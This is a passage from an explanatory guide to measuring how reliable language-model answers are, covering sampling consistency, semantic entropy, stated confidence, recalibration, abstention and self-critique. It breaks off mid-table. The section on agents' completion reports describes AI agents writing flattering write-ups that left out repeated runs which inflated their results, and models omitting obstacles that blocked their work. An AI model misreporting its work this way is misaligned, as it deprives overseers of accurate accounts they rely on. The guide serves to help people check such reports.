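Entropy and the winner's share of the votes can rank questions differently. A five-five split has an entropy of 0.69, lower than in the example, even though each answer has only half the samples. A labelled sample can show which score works better for a given task.

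Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT-30B, an early open model, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a supplied passage. On the trivia questions, the ten samples had 3.9 different meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ran a larger test with sentence-length answers. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping by meaning. Estimating each group's probability from its share of the samples worked about as well as using the model's probabilities, so the method also works with models whose providers don't reveal them.

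### Checking one claim at a time

Semantic entropy works less well on whole paragraphs. Two biographies that differ on one fact don't entail each other, so they go into separate groups. If each of ten biographies differs from the others on at least one fact, the entropy is at its maximum, even if they agree on most facts.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, proposed checking each sentence instead:

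1. Generate the answer to be checked at temperature zero.
2. Draw more answers to the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. Split the first answer into sentences.
4. For each sentence and each extra answer, ask a language model whether the extra answer supports the sentence. Score "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.
5. Average the scores for each sentence. A high average means that few of the extra answers support it.

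If 15 of 20 extra answers support a sentence, its score is 0.25.

The researchers had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and compared each with 20 more samples. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured how well the scores separated these sentences from the accurate ones by averaging precision over all cutoffs. SelfCheckGPT reached 93.4%, compared with 87.5% for the best score based on GPT-3's own token probabilities and 73.0% for random scores. For finding the accurate sentences, the figures were 67.1%, 54.0% and 27.0%, in the same order. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, so the precision figures wouldn't apply to them.

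Checking an answer against a trusted source works better than checking it against more samples. When the researchers compared each sentence with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of with other samples, the correlation between the passages' scores and human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

A sentence can still be too large a unit, because it may contain both a true claim and a false one. An extra answer may also leave out a true fact. If only four of 20 biographies mention a person's school, and all four name the same one, the sentence about the school would still score 0.8 because the other 16 don't support it.

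Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by asking about each fact directly. They split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. They calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the claim's questions. This average separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

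### Choosing the most typical answer

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) replaces vote counting with another prompt. This prompt contains the question and all the sampled answers, usually eight, and asks the model which answer is most consistent with the others. The method, called **universal self-consistency**, returns that answer unchanged and works even when no two answers match exactly. For example, when the answers were different lists of names, the model chose the list whose names appeared most often in the others.

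TruthfulQA is a set of open-ended questions that tests whether models answer truthfully. Google's PaLM 2-L answered 67.7% of them truthfully with universal self-consistency, compared with 62.9% when one of the samples was picked at random. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose from 80.6% to 82.5%. On school mathematics problems, where ordinary voting is possible, PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% with universal self-consistency and 90.4% with voting.

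The instruction affects which answer the model picks. When the researchers asked it to pick the most detailed summary of a government report instead of the most consistent one, a score for word overlap with an expert's summary rose from 40.2 to 42.4. Word overlap doesn't show that the detailed summaries contained fewer errors.

Universal self-consistency always returns an answer, no matter how much the samples disagree, and gives no score for deciding whether to reject it. It also handles large numbers of samples poorly. In the original experiments, accuracy on school mathematics fell when the number of samples rose from 8 to 16, possibly because the prompt became too long or the model miscounted.

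Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, found a similar problem with newer models. With Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy on programming problems fell by about two points as they added candidates, and on tasks with long answers there were eventually too many candidates to fit in the prompt. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) adds that the extra prompt takes time to process and that the model may favour some answers for reasons unrelated to agreement.

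Ontalvilla and colleagues used embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content usually have similar embeddings. Their method groups the answers by embedding, finds the largest group and returns the answer nearest its centre. With up to 256 samples, it beat a random choice by up to 17 percentage points on mathematics and 4 on programming, and its accuracy generally rose or levelled off as they added samples. Choi and Li (2026), in *ModeX*, also select the most typical answer without using a model as a judge.

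### Deciding whether two answers mean the same

All these methods depend on recognising when differently worded texts agree. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model trained to detect entailment, and its labels matched hand labels for 92.7% of trivia answers and 95.5% of answers about a passage. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked whether the first answer entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared human groupings with those produced by a language model, an entailment model and embeddings. None of the three methods was best on every measure.

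*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested these tools on pairs of answers chosen to be difficult and found large errors. Each row shows an average over 1,000 pairs.

| Pair of answers | Tool | Similarity given | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence with the key fact changed | Embeddings | 0.91 | Different |
| Same fact at very different lengths | Entailment model | 0.29 | Same |
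| Full sentence and one-word answer | Entailment model | 0.27 | Same |

Embeddings can therefore hide a contradiction, while entailment models can make a model look doubtful when only its wording varies.

The researchers then trained a model to compare answers. They sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B and had another language model mark each one right or wrong. They used pairs of right answers to the same question as examples of answers with the same meaning, and pairs with one right and one wrong answer as examples of answers with different meanings. The trained model takes each answer together with the question as input.

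Using it to group answers raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.61 to 0.73 across 18 combinations of model and dataset, half of which involved questions about images. It also cut the time spent comparing answers from about 1.2 seconds per question to 0.03. The baseline of 0.61 is well below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. The two studies used different models and questions, but part of the gap may come from the comparison step, because Hoche and colleagues' baseline used an entailment model and Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5.

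Whether two answers are equivalent can also depend on the question. OATML, the Oxford group that developed semantic entropy, describes an example in its blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames, where the difference mattered. The group recommends inspecting some real comparisons before relying on the method. A practical way to do this is to label pairs of answers from the intended task by hand and count wrong merges and wrong splits separately, because wrong merges make the model's answers look more consistent than they are and wrong splits make them look less consistent.

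### How many samples to draw and what they cost

The number of model calls grows differently in each method. These figures use the settings from the original experiments and also include a version of SelfCheckGPT that uses less compute.

| Method | Answers generated | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 10 | Up to 45 pairs, in both directions |
| SelfCheckGPT, 8 sentences, 20 samples | 21 | 160 |
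| SelfCheckGPT, 8 sentences, 4 samples | 5 | 32 |
| Universal self-consistency, 8 samples | 8 | One long prompt |

Fewer samples are often enough. Cutting the number from 20 to four lowered SelfCheckGPT's correlation with human ratings only from 0.78 to 0.76. OATML says about five samples are plenty for semantic entropy and estimates that the whole process, including comparisons, takes roughly ten times as much computation as an ordinary answer. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists six times as much with five samples and 11 times with ten. In its tests of 12 models on long answers about images, methods that sampled answers and compared their meanings were best at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

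*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids sampling in regular use by training a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The method requires access to those activations, which commercial providers rarely give.

If the sampling temperature is too low, the samples agree because they hardly vary, and if it is too high, the answers get worse. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference.

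When an AI agent works through a task in many steps, an uncertainty score taken early may be of little use. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested semantic entropy and other uncertainty scores on 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The scores predicted failure poorly until the agent had nearly finished.

### Errors repeated in every sample

Sampling can flag an answer that the model makes up afresh each time. Farquhar and colleagues call such errors confabulations. A model asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. If a model had learned the wrong variant from its training data and gave it every time, the semantic entropy would be zero and the answer would pass the check.

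Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as the wrong answer the model gave at temperature zero. They then built two test sets for each model, one in which every error was self-consistent and one in which every error varied. The two sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones.

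For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied across samples but only 0.46 on self-consistent errors. Across four models and two sets of questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied and from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

The definition explains much of this drop, because errors whose samples all match have very low entropy. The AUROC can even fall below 0.5, since some right answers vary between samples and so have higher entropy than these errors. Scores that don't rely on agreement also got worse, which is more informative. For the same model and questions, the AUROC of a classifier trained on the model's activations fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

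Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger model's remaining errors are therefore more likely to be ones that sampling can't detect. Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong short answers match more often, which is another reason to expect this in newer models.

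As a remedy, Tan and colleagues propose using a second model, which reads the question and the first model's answer. A small classifier estimates from the second model's activations whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of this estimate and one from the first model's activations. For Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on science questions, adding the second model raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. With classifiers trained on trivia questions instead, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

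The choice of second model matters. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors, the first model's classifier alone had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Second model | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.879 |

Size made more difference here than coming from another model family. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting ignored the first model's activations altogether.

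A second model can help because different models often repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That figure excludes questions where Llama made the same error only some of the time, so single answers from the two models could share an error more often.

The method needs labelled answers for training and a second model whose activations are accessible. Users of commercial models can still compare answers from two models, although Tan and colleagues note that earlier methods of this kind need 10 to 20 extra samples per question.

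### Right answers that vary

The opposite mistake is to treat every difference as a sign of error. If someone asks a model to name a French city and five cities each appear twice in ten samples, the semantic entropy is 1.61, twice the figure in the bridge example, even though every answer is right.

*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and Rosati, 2023) tested OpenAI models on number sequences with more than one valid continuation. The models' answers were consistent 67% to 82% of the time on average, but the models usually also gave substantial probability to alternative answers. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows mathematically that semantic entropy measures only the spread of meanings in one model's answers. That spread can be wide because the question has several good answers or because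 the model lacks the information to answer it, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Differences in detail can cause false alarms too. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The two-way entailment test put these in separate groups, so Farquhar and colleagues' system flagged the answer as a likely confabulation.

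A more precise question can prevent some of these false alarms. Asking for the year removes the difference between the two BSkyB answers. The instructions for comparing answers can also state which differences matter. A labelled sample should include questions with several right answers, so that wrongly rejected answers to them count towards the false rejection rate. If the user wants variety, as with a request for restaurant suggestions, disagreement is weak evidence of error. Each suggestion then needs its own check, such as whether the restaurant exists and is open.

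## Asking the model how likely its answer is to be right

Asking the model how likely a single answer is to be right takes less compute than sampling and comparing several answers. The score it gives may rank right answers above wrong ones (measured by AUROC), be accurate as a probability (calibration), do both or do neither. In most recent tests, the scores help somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but are much too high as probabilities.

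### Three ways to ask

**P(True)** is the probability a model gives to "True" when a prompt asks whether a proposed answer is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced it with a prompt like this one:

```
Question: In which year did the bridge open?
Proposed answer: 1932
Is the proposed answer:
(A) True
(B) False
The proposed answer is:
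```

The model doesn't have to write a reply. Software reads the probabilities p(A) and p(B) that it gives to the two letters as the next token, and calculates

P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

If "A" (true) gets a probability of 0.60, "B" (false) gets 0.20 and other tokens share the rest, P(True) is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. A prompt can also ask the model to answer "True" or "False" instead of with a letter. A model may have separate tokens for "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a space in front, so the software should add up the probabilities of each word's variants. Either version requires a provider that reveals token probabilities.

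A **stated confidence** is the probability a model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right. A typical prompt is "Answer the question, then give the chance that your answer is right, from 0% to 100%." The score is that percentage divided by 100. Any model can be prompted this way, but the number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and many models write 95% or more almost every time.

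A **prediction before answering** comes from a prompt that contains the question but no candidate answer, with an instruction such as "Without answering this question, give the chance that you would answer it correctly." The score is again the stated number, or the output of a small component trained for the purpose. Every candidate answer to a question gets the same score, so the prediction can't help choose among them. It can help decide, before generating an answer, whether to attempt the question or send it to a stronger model.

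### Why the early results were encouraging

Kadavath and colleagues tested four of Anthropic's models from 2022, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, larger models were better calibrated, and the largest was well calibrated even on questions it found hard.

The models' training helps explain this. A model trained to predict the next token does best on average if the tokens it gives a 70% probability turn up 70% of the time. Lettered options turn a question into this kind of prediction, with one token for each answer. Without them, the model has to divide its probability among different wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so no single number represents its confidence in the answer. But accuracy and calibration both got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above",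 because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

Models had more difficulty judging their own answers than judging options that people had written. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 worked examples improved the calibration but did little to help rank right answers above wrong ones. Listing five sampled answers in the prompt before asking about one of them helped more on short-answer tasks than on programs and long solutions.

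Most of this work used models that had only learned to predict text. Chat models are trained further, with rewards for answers people prefer, which shifts probability towards those answers. Kadavath and colleagues tested one such model and found it badly overconfident. They largely fixed this on three sets of questions by applying a temperature of 2.5 to its probabilities. For a choice between two options, that means dividing the logarithm of the odds by 2.5, so a probability of 99% becomes 86%. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could correct. Today's models have had far more of it, so the 2022 results can suggest formats to try but don't show how well calibrated a current model is.

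### Newer tests of P(True) and stated confidence

Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, gave models 2,000 questions about tables from Wikipedia.

| Model | Answers right | Mean stated confidence | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 88.9% | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.6% | 95.5% | 0.66 | 0.61 |
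| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.0% | 98.5% | 0.52 | 0.57 |

P(True) was close to guessing for all three models. Stated confidence was no better for Llama, but it was the best score tested for Gemini. GPT-4o, the most accurate model, was right 76.2% of the time but stated an average confidence of 99.5%. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

Agreement between answers was more dependable than P(True). Voss gave each model the same table in four file formats and counted how many of the four answers matched. This count had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.78 for the three models listed in the table. On a harder set of 836 table questions, the AUROC of P(True) ranged from 0.77 for GPT-4o to 0.42 for Gemini, whose wrong answers tended to get higher scores than its right ones. Agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85 for the three models tested. Voss's prompt asked only whether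 the answer was correct, without the worked examples that had helped in 2022, so a better prompt might close some of the gap.

Tables may also be unusually hard to judge. In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026), P(True) had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.71 on general, academic and medical questions. The paper also suggests that, across model families, a more accurate model isn't necessarily a better judge of its own answers. It compared GPT-4.1 with Ministral-3-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. GPT-4.1 got 42% of the medical questions right and Ministral got 20%, but Ministral was very slightly better at ranking its own answers (0.65 against 0.64). Kadavath and colleagues found that self-evaluation improved with size, but their models all came from one family with the same training.

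Stated confidence did worst in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (Woo, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Each of 13 models, most of them small, wrote two solutions to a problem, picked one as better and stated its confidence in the choice. Over 17,420 choices, average confidence was only half a percentage point higher for right choices than for wrong ones. A choice counted as right if it matched the majority of three other language models, which were unanimous on only 53% to 75% of the problems. Errors in the majority's judgments would shrink the measured difference, but probably not from a large one to almost nothing.

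### When a second prompt beats the answer's own probability

Asking about an answer takes an extra call to the model. It has to beat a score that comes free with the answer, namely the probability the model gave to the answer's own tokens. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, made this comparison for five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The free score starts with

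s(a) = Σ log p(token),

added up over the tokens of option a. The confidence in the chosen option is e^s(a) divided by the sum of e^s over all the options. This total favours short options, so a common variant divides s(a) by the number of tokens first. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Model and questions | Average per token | Total | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, school science | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
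| Qwen2.5-7B, common misconceptions | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, school science | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, common misconceptions | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

How much the second prompt helped depended on the task, the model family, the prompt's wording and the score it was compared with. It was clearly useful for Qwen on science questions. On the misconceptions, it did better than the average but worse than the total, and for the DeepSeek model, which is about the same size, it did worse than both. Wording mattered mainly on the misconceptions, where asking a smaller Qwen model to "audit" the answer raised its AUROC from 0.55 to 0.62.

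The difference between the two sets of questions may arise because a model that has learned a misconception both gives it as an answer and judges it to be true, while a model that has made a mistake in reasoning is more likely to notice it when checking the answer. Phalod offers this only as an interpretation, since the two sets differ in other ways too.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) found that, in Qwen2.5-7B, these scores also react differently to the same conversation. As a user kept sending follow-up messages, the model's stated confidence fell, even when its accuracy didn't change. The probability of the answer's tokens often rose on the same turns, while P(True) barely moved when the user just asked again. But P(True) fell by 0.85 on average on questions where a user talked the model out of a right answer by suggesting a wrong one, so it could help catch answers that a model has adopted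 from the user. A cutoff chosen for one of these scores shouldn't be applied to another.

### Predicting success before trying

Models can learn to better predict, before answering a question, whether they will get it right. Kadavath and colleagues called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained a model, with a small added component, to predict the share of correct answers for each question. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86.

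In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models express the prediction as a choice between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger model. Before they were trained to make this choice, models overestimated their ability and kept too many problems for themselves. The researchers labelled each mathematics problem as solvable if the model got it right at least once in five attempts. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a choice that matched the label and −1 for one that didn't.

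They scored the choices with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two options and averages the results, so a model that always chooses the same option scores badly. Training raised Qwen3-4B's score on mathematics from 0.51 to 0.80. Agreement among five sampled answers scored 0.78 on the same problems, but this method required solving each problem five times, while the trained model used about 151 tokens to decide.

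Training a model to predict whether its answers are right can damage its ability to answer correctly. Qwen3-4B kept only 13% of its original performance on mathematics when the researchers trained it to imitate the labels directly, whereas reinforcement learning did not reduce performance.

Matching the overall success rate isn't enough either. Another version, trained to imitate a stronger model's explanations, chose to attempt 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its choices were right, compared with the 81.8% that would have been right if it had attempted every problem.

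### Good ranking with bad probabilities

In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The model gave a probability for each one, then attempted them all over about three weeks, with web access and several copies working in parallel. The researchers excluded eight conjectures that were already settled when the model made its predictions and five that they found to be badly stated. The model settled nine of the remaining 87, with proofs or counterexamples checked in Lean.

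| Stated chance | Problems | Resolved | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Resolving nine open conjectures is remarkable, but the model's stated chances of success were much too high. They averaged 61.7%, which would have meant about 54 resolved conjectures, while the actual rate was 10.3%. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, and giving every problem a 50% chance would have scored 0.25.

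The AUROC was nevertheless 0.714. Dividing every stated chance by six would bring the mean down to the true rate without changing the AUROC. The order of the scores is useful to someone who can attempt only some of the problems. The 17 problems with a stated chance of 75% or more included four of the nine successes, whereas 17 chosen at random would include about two on average. But taking a stated 80% to mean a four-in-five chance would badly mislead that person.

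When the model was overconfident, it had often reduced a conjecture to a simpler claim that seemed provable, then failed to prove that claim. This happened on the only problem where it gave its confidence as 90%.

Nine successes are too few to measure precisely how well the model's predictions rank the problems. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the AUROC of roughly 0.52 to 0.91, but this is too narrow because the successes were not independent, as one argument settled two of the nine problems and another settled three. The model was clearly overconfident on these problems. But it picked them because it predicted that it would succeed, which tends to select the problems where it overestimated its chances most, so its predictions might be less inflated on problems chosen by someone else.

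### Recalibration

If a score ranks well but is inflated, labelled answers can correct it. **Recalibration** replaces each score with the share of answers that turned out right at that score:

1. Collect answers from real use with their scores, and label each one right or wrong.
2. Group the answers by score and find the share that are right in each group, or fit a smooth curve.
3. Replace the score of each new answer with the corresponding share.
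4. Test the result on labelled answers that played no part in step 2.

Suppose a model states only three levels of confidence, and we label 400 of its answers, of which 244 (61%) are right. The third column below gives the recalibrated scores. The last column shows what happens if the model is then given harder questions and gets only 30% right. We assume that the model still states each level of confidence as often as before among its right answers, and as often as before among its wrong answers.

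| Stated confidence | Right in the labelled sample | Recalibrated score | Actually right on harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 150 of 200 | 75% | 45% |
| 80% | 66 of 120 | 55% | 25% |
| 60% | 28 of 80 | 35% | 13% |

The recalibrated scores fit the original questions perfectly but are 22 to 30 points too high on the harder ones. The ranking is exactly as good as before. If we knew the success rate on the harder questions, we could correct the scores by multiplying every score's odds by the same factor, here 0.27. This would turn a score of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) into 45% (about 0.8 to 1). In practice, we would need new labels to find that success rate.

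With few labels, a curve is safer than many small groups. Platt scaling, a common choice, fits the two numbers a and b in

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)),

where s is the original score and p the corrected one. Voss used it on Llama's stated confidence, and the expected calibration error on separate test questions fell from 0.315 to 0.029. The AUROC stayed at 0.518. The corrected scores were honest, but hardly more useful than giving every answer the model's average success rate. Adding facts about the question, such as the size of the table and the number of words, raised the AUROC to 0.619, because these can change the order of the answers.

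A real change of task can make the estimates worse than the change in the example did. Kadavath and colleagues applied the predictor they had trained on trivia to other tasks. When the task was to supply the missing last word of a passage, it gave low scores to almost everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than always answering 50% would give. On arithmetic it ranked the questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but its Brier score was 0.194, which training on arithmetic cut to 0.042. On school mathematics problems, which were never in its training data, training on more tasks turned it from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The error on new questions may therefore not even be in the same direction.

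A model can become miscalibrated when the mix of questions changes. If it gives every answer a 70% chance of being right, and is right on 90% of algebra questions and 50% of geometry questions, it is perfectly calibrated on an equal mix but 20 points too confident when all the questions are about geometry. Woo and colleagues found that averages can hide failures like this. The model with the lowest overall calibration error of the 13 matched the judges' choice only about half the time, no better than chance. Where there are enough labels, calibration should be checked separately for each kind of question, and it helps to label a few new answers regularly once the system is in use.

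### Choosing when to abstain

A system can use the score to withhold doubtful answers, either by telling the user that it doesn't know or by passing the question on. It then answers only when the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of wrong answers, but also the number of questions answered. To choose a threshold, developers can sort the labelled answers by score and calculate, for each possible threshold, the share of questions answered (the coverage) and the share of those answers that are wrong.

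Phalod's results for Qwen2.5-7B show how much this can vary. The table gives the share of wrong answers when the model answered only the questions with the highest P(True).

| Questions answered | Wrong, school science | Wrong, common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39.8% | 47.1% |
| 80% | 27.1% | 39.5% |
| 50% | 12.1% | 35.1% |

To keep errors to 10%, the model could answer 46% of the science questions but only 0.3% of those about misconceptions. These figures use the best thresholds chosen in hindsight, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably do a little worse.

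If the scores are calibrated, the penalty for a mistake determines the threshold. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), as with retrying. For c = 2, the threshold is 67%. In the recalibration example, only the answers with 95% stated confidence qualify, with a recalibrated score of 75%. Each gains 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.25 points on average, and the system answers half of the questions.

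On the harder questions, the same rule still accepts every answer scored at 95%, but only 45% of them are right. Each accepted answer is worth 0.45 − 2 × 0.55 = −0.65 on average, so abstaining from every question would be better. This problem is hard to notice from the scores alone, because the share of questions answered falls only from 50% to 41%.

Some scores have no useful threshold. When a model states 95% or more for almost every answer, a threshold below 95% accepts nearly all of them, and a higher one may reject nearly all of them. In Khaitan and colleagues' study, even a threshold of 80% would have left nine problems, of which the model resolved three. Anyone setting an abstention rule therefore needs to test whether any threshold meets the required error rate before choosing one.

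### An agent's report that the work is done

An AI agent usually finishes a long task with a message describing what it did. A message such as "All tests pass and the feature is complete" implies a confidence of nearly 100%. The same model that did the work wrote the message, so readers should treat it like any other confidence score from that model.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes two such reports. Their group, Epoch AI, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a method for training language models. It compared the results with a recently published method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the published method's gain, and Fable's didn't improve performance.

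The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by luck. If scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if nothing has changed. Both models noted in their transcripts that this would inflate their results. Fable's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only briefly and for only some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups described the new methods in detail, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was deliberate and how much was confusion.

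Little in the write-ups was directly false, so checking them sentence by sentence would have missed the problem. Such a check would also miss an agent's failure to mention something that went wrong. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than an earlier model to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. It is therefore worth asking the agent explicitly what it couldn't do.

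These reports can also be checked against a labelled sample of tasks, whose outcomes are known from tests or human review. The false acceptance rate is the share of failed tasks that the agent reported as finished. If that rate is high, the agent's report adds little evidence that a task succeeded, however detailed it is.

An agent's report is easier to check if the user asks it to include every run (including failed ones), the file or test result behind each claim, and a list of requirements the agent didn't verify. Software can then compare the number of runs in the report with the number in the logs and confirm that each file exists. The logs have to come from the system that ran the agent, because logs written by the agent could repeat the report's errors.

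## Asking a model to find and fix errors

**Self-critique** means prompting a model to look for errors in its own answer, and often then prompting it to revise the answer. Unlike a confidence score, a critique can show what is wrong and how to fix it. Self-critique needs no test suite or formal rules, but revising has often made answers worse when the model had only its own judgement to go on.

### Deciding, locating and repairing

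To correct an answer, a model has to detect that it is wrong, locate the error and fix it. If the model flags a correct answer as wrong, it may replace that answer with an incorrect one. If it misses an error, the wrong answer stays and appears to have passed a check. If it locates the error in the wrong step, the fix can break a correct step and leave the original error in place. Even if the model locates the error correctly, its fix may introduce a new one.

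Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Revision corrects 6 of the 30 wrong answers but makes 9 of the 70 right ones wrong, leaving 67 right. Counting only the six corrections would make revision look useful even though it lowered the score.

In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) give the change in accuracy as

change = (1 − a)r − ad,

where a is the share of answers that are right at first, r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and d is the share of right answers that it breaks. Here r is 6/30, or 20%, and d is 9/70, or about 13%. The loop repairs wrong answers at a higher rate than it breaks right ones, but there are more right answers to break. With the same two rates, the result depends on how good the model was to begin with:

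| Right at first | Repaired | Broken | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12.0 | 5.1 | 46.9 |
| 70 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 67.0 |
| 90 | 2.0 | 11.6 | 80.4 |

Revising only the answers that a check flags as suspicious can change the result. If the check flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones in the middle row, the model revises 18 wrong answers and 14 right ones. At the same rates as before, it repairs 3.6 and breaks 1.8, so accuracy rises to 71.8%. Accuracy improves because the model leaves most of the right answers unrevised.

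Finding an error seems to be harder for a model than fixing it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that models had difficulty finding mistakes even in clear-cut cases. When the researchers supplied the location of the mistake and had the model continue from there, results improved on all five reasoning tasks. The location also told the model that a mistake existed, so the model only had to correct it. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble locating the first wrong step in a solution even when they had a correct solution to compare it with. According to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models locate errors more accurately when they write their reasoning as a series of separate thoughts. They can then go back to the thought before the error and try again.

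### Critique and revision

*Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) introduced a widely copied pair of prompts to use after the model has answered. The first is "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The second is "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer." The method is called Recursive Criticism and Improvement, or **RCI**.

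In one example, Valerie earns $5,000 a month, half as much as her brother, and their mother earns twice as much as the two combined. The task is to find the family's total monthly income. The model first answered $30,000, which is the mother's income alone. It then wrote in its critique that the total should include everyone, and correctly revised its answer to $45,000.

In the main experiments, the loop ran for up to two rounds and stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key. Kim and colleagues also ran it without the key. The table shows the percentage of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that were correct.

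| Questions | One answer | RCI, stopped by the answer key | RCI without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
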